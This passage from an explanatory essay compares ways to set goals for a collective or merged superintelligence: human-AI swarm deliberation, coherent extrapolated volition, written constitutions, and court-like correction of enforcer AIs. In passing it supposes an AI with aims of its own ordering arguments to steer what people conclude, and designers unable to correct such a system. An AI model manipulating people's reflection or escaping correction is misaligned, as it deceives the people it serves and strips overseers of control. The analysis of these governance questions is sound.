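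Rosenberg could answer that companies fail because managers give orders and staff fear for their jobs, while his groups discuss a question as equals until they converge. Discussion among equals may remove some of the pressure, but it would not protect outsiders, since a group of lenders could sincerely agree on a plan that harms borrowers. It also would not guarantee that objections spread. If each AI agent has a 90% chance of passing on a minority's objection, the objection has only a 59% chance of being passed on five times in a row. The company that designs those agents would decide what they treat as worth repeating, which would give it some control over what the group concludes.

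Of the four questions, the proposal helps most with setting goals and correcting them. The members supply the purpose and can change their minds, and people who object can refuse to take part. A group that depends on human cooperation would struggle to pursue a goal that almost everybody hates. But this dependence also slows the group. Four minutes is quick for 240 people but very slow for a swarm of AI agents, so organisations racing each other might let AI do more of the deliberating, until the human members mostly approved conclusions they had not reached themselves.

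### Coherent extrapolated volition

People disagree about values and may be wrong about them, so a collective that followed their present wishes could preserve their mistakes. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a goal called coherent extrapolated volition, under which a superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had longer to reflect, and would act on those wishes to the extent that they agreed. Bostrom discussed the idea at length in his 2014 book.

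Suppose some people want to settle Mars and others object because they fear destroying life there. If there is no life on Mars, better knowledge would remove the disagreement, and the system could help settle the planet. If some people still objected because they valued an untouched planet for its own sake, the system would have no coherent wish to act on.

This procedure is particularly attractive for a merged superintelligence because two countries that would never accept each other's goals might both accept it. Each would expect reflection to prove it right, just as Alice and Bob each expected to be right when they bet on the colour of a cake. One country would probably be disappointed, but only after the system had been built.

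By choosing a procedure, designers could make the superintelligence pursue whatever the procedure recommended, without foreseeing what that would be. Similarly, people who write a country's constitution decide how it will hold elections and make laws, but they don't choose who wins. The designers would still have much more control than they would over a system whose goal came from an accident of training. Using a procedure may also be better than choosing the goal directly, because it does not force everyone to live by the opinions of a few engineers.

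But the designers' opinions enter through the procedure, because they have to decide whose wishes count, what reflection involves, and how much agreement is enough. The choice of whose wishes count could settle the result. Suppose the procedure includes AI systems that qualify as persons, and gives each person equal weight. If there are 8 billion humans and somebody runs 12 billion copies of one model, the copies have 60% of the weight. Excluding the copies would avoid this, but would be unjust if they really were persons with interests of their own. Trivedi and colleagues argue that every objective function favours some values over others, which applies to a rule for combining wishes as much as to a list of goals.

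They also point out that people's preferences change through their interactions, including with AI systems. There may therefore be no single answer to what a person would want after reflection. Someone who first heard the arguments for settling Mars might reach a different conclusion from someone who first heard the arguments against it. The system would have to choose the order in which to present the arguments, and if it had aims of its own, it could choose the order that served those aims.

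Suppose the procedure recommends something the designers find appalling. If they can overrule it, their present values still decide the outcome, but if they cannot, they lose the ability to correct the system when they may need it most. A compromise would let them stop the system but not choose a different goal for it. They could then prevent a disaster without imposing their own plans, although they might also stop the system from acting on a moral truth they were not ready to accept.

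### Constitutions for a superintelligence

Designers could instead write the principles down. Developers already do this for present models, and some writers have suggested drafting a constitution for a superintelligence. These writers favour a short text because people know little about the situations the system would face. They disagree about whether the constitution should put humans first or treat them the same as any other mind that can suffer.

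A text leaves fewer questions about control open than an extrapolation does. People can read it before anyone switches the system on, so they have some idea of what to expect, and a rule for amendments would specify who may correct the system. A text also makes its writers' values easy to see and dispute. But it would preserve their mistakes, which extrapolation was supposed to avoid. They could reduce this problem by making a few principles permanent, such as a ban on deceiving people, and leaving the rest open to amendment.

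The main weakness is that a text has no effect unless training or some institution makes the system follow it. In a collective, someone must also settle disagreements about what the text requires, and that interpreter could gradually become more important than the text.

Evans and colleagues would borrow the separation of powers from human constitutions. They want governments to use AI systems with explicit values, such as fairness and due process, to check the AI systems of companies and of other branches of government. This would be safer than a single interpreter if the systems were independent. If every branch ran a copy of the same model, the copies might all misread the constitution in the same way.

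Separate enforcement could also help with Dai's problem that whoever could correct a merged system could delete the other side's goal. A reply in the discussion under *Corrigibility* considers a related case, an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. Neither party could be given the power to correct it, but a court could. The court could work slowly because it would only correct the enforcer, not do the enforcing. Its judges would have the final say over what the treaty meant, and the parties would have to agree on how to choose them before either gave up control of its own AI.
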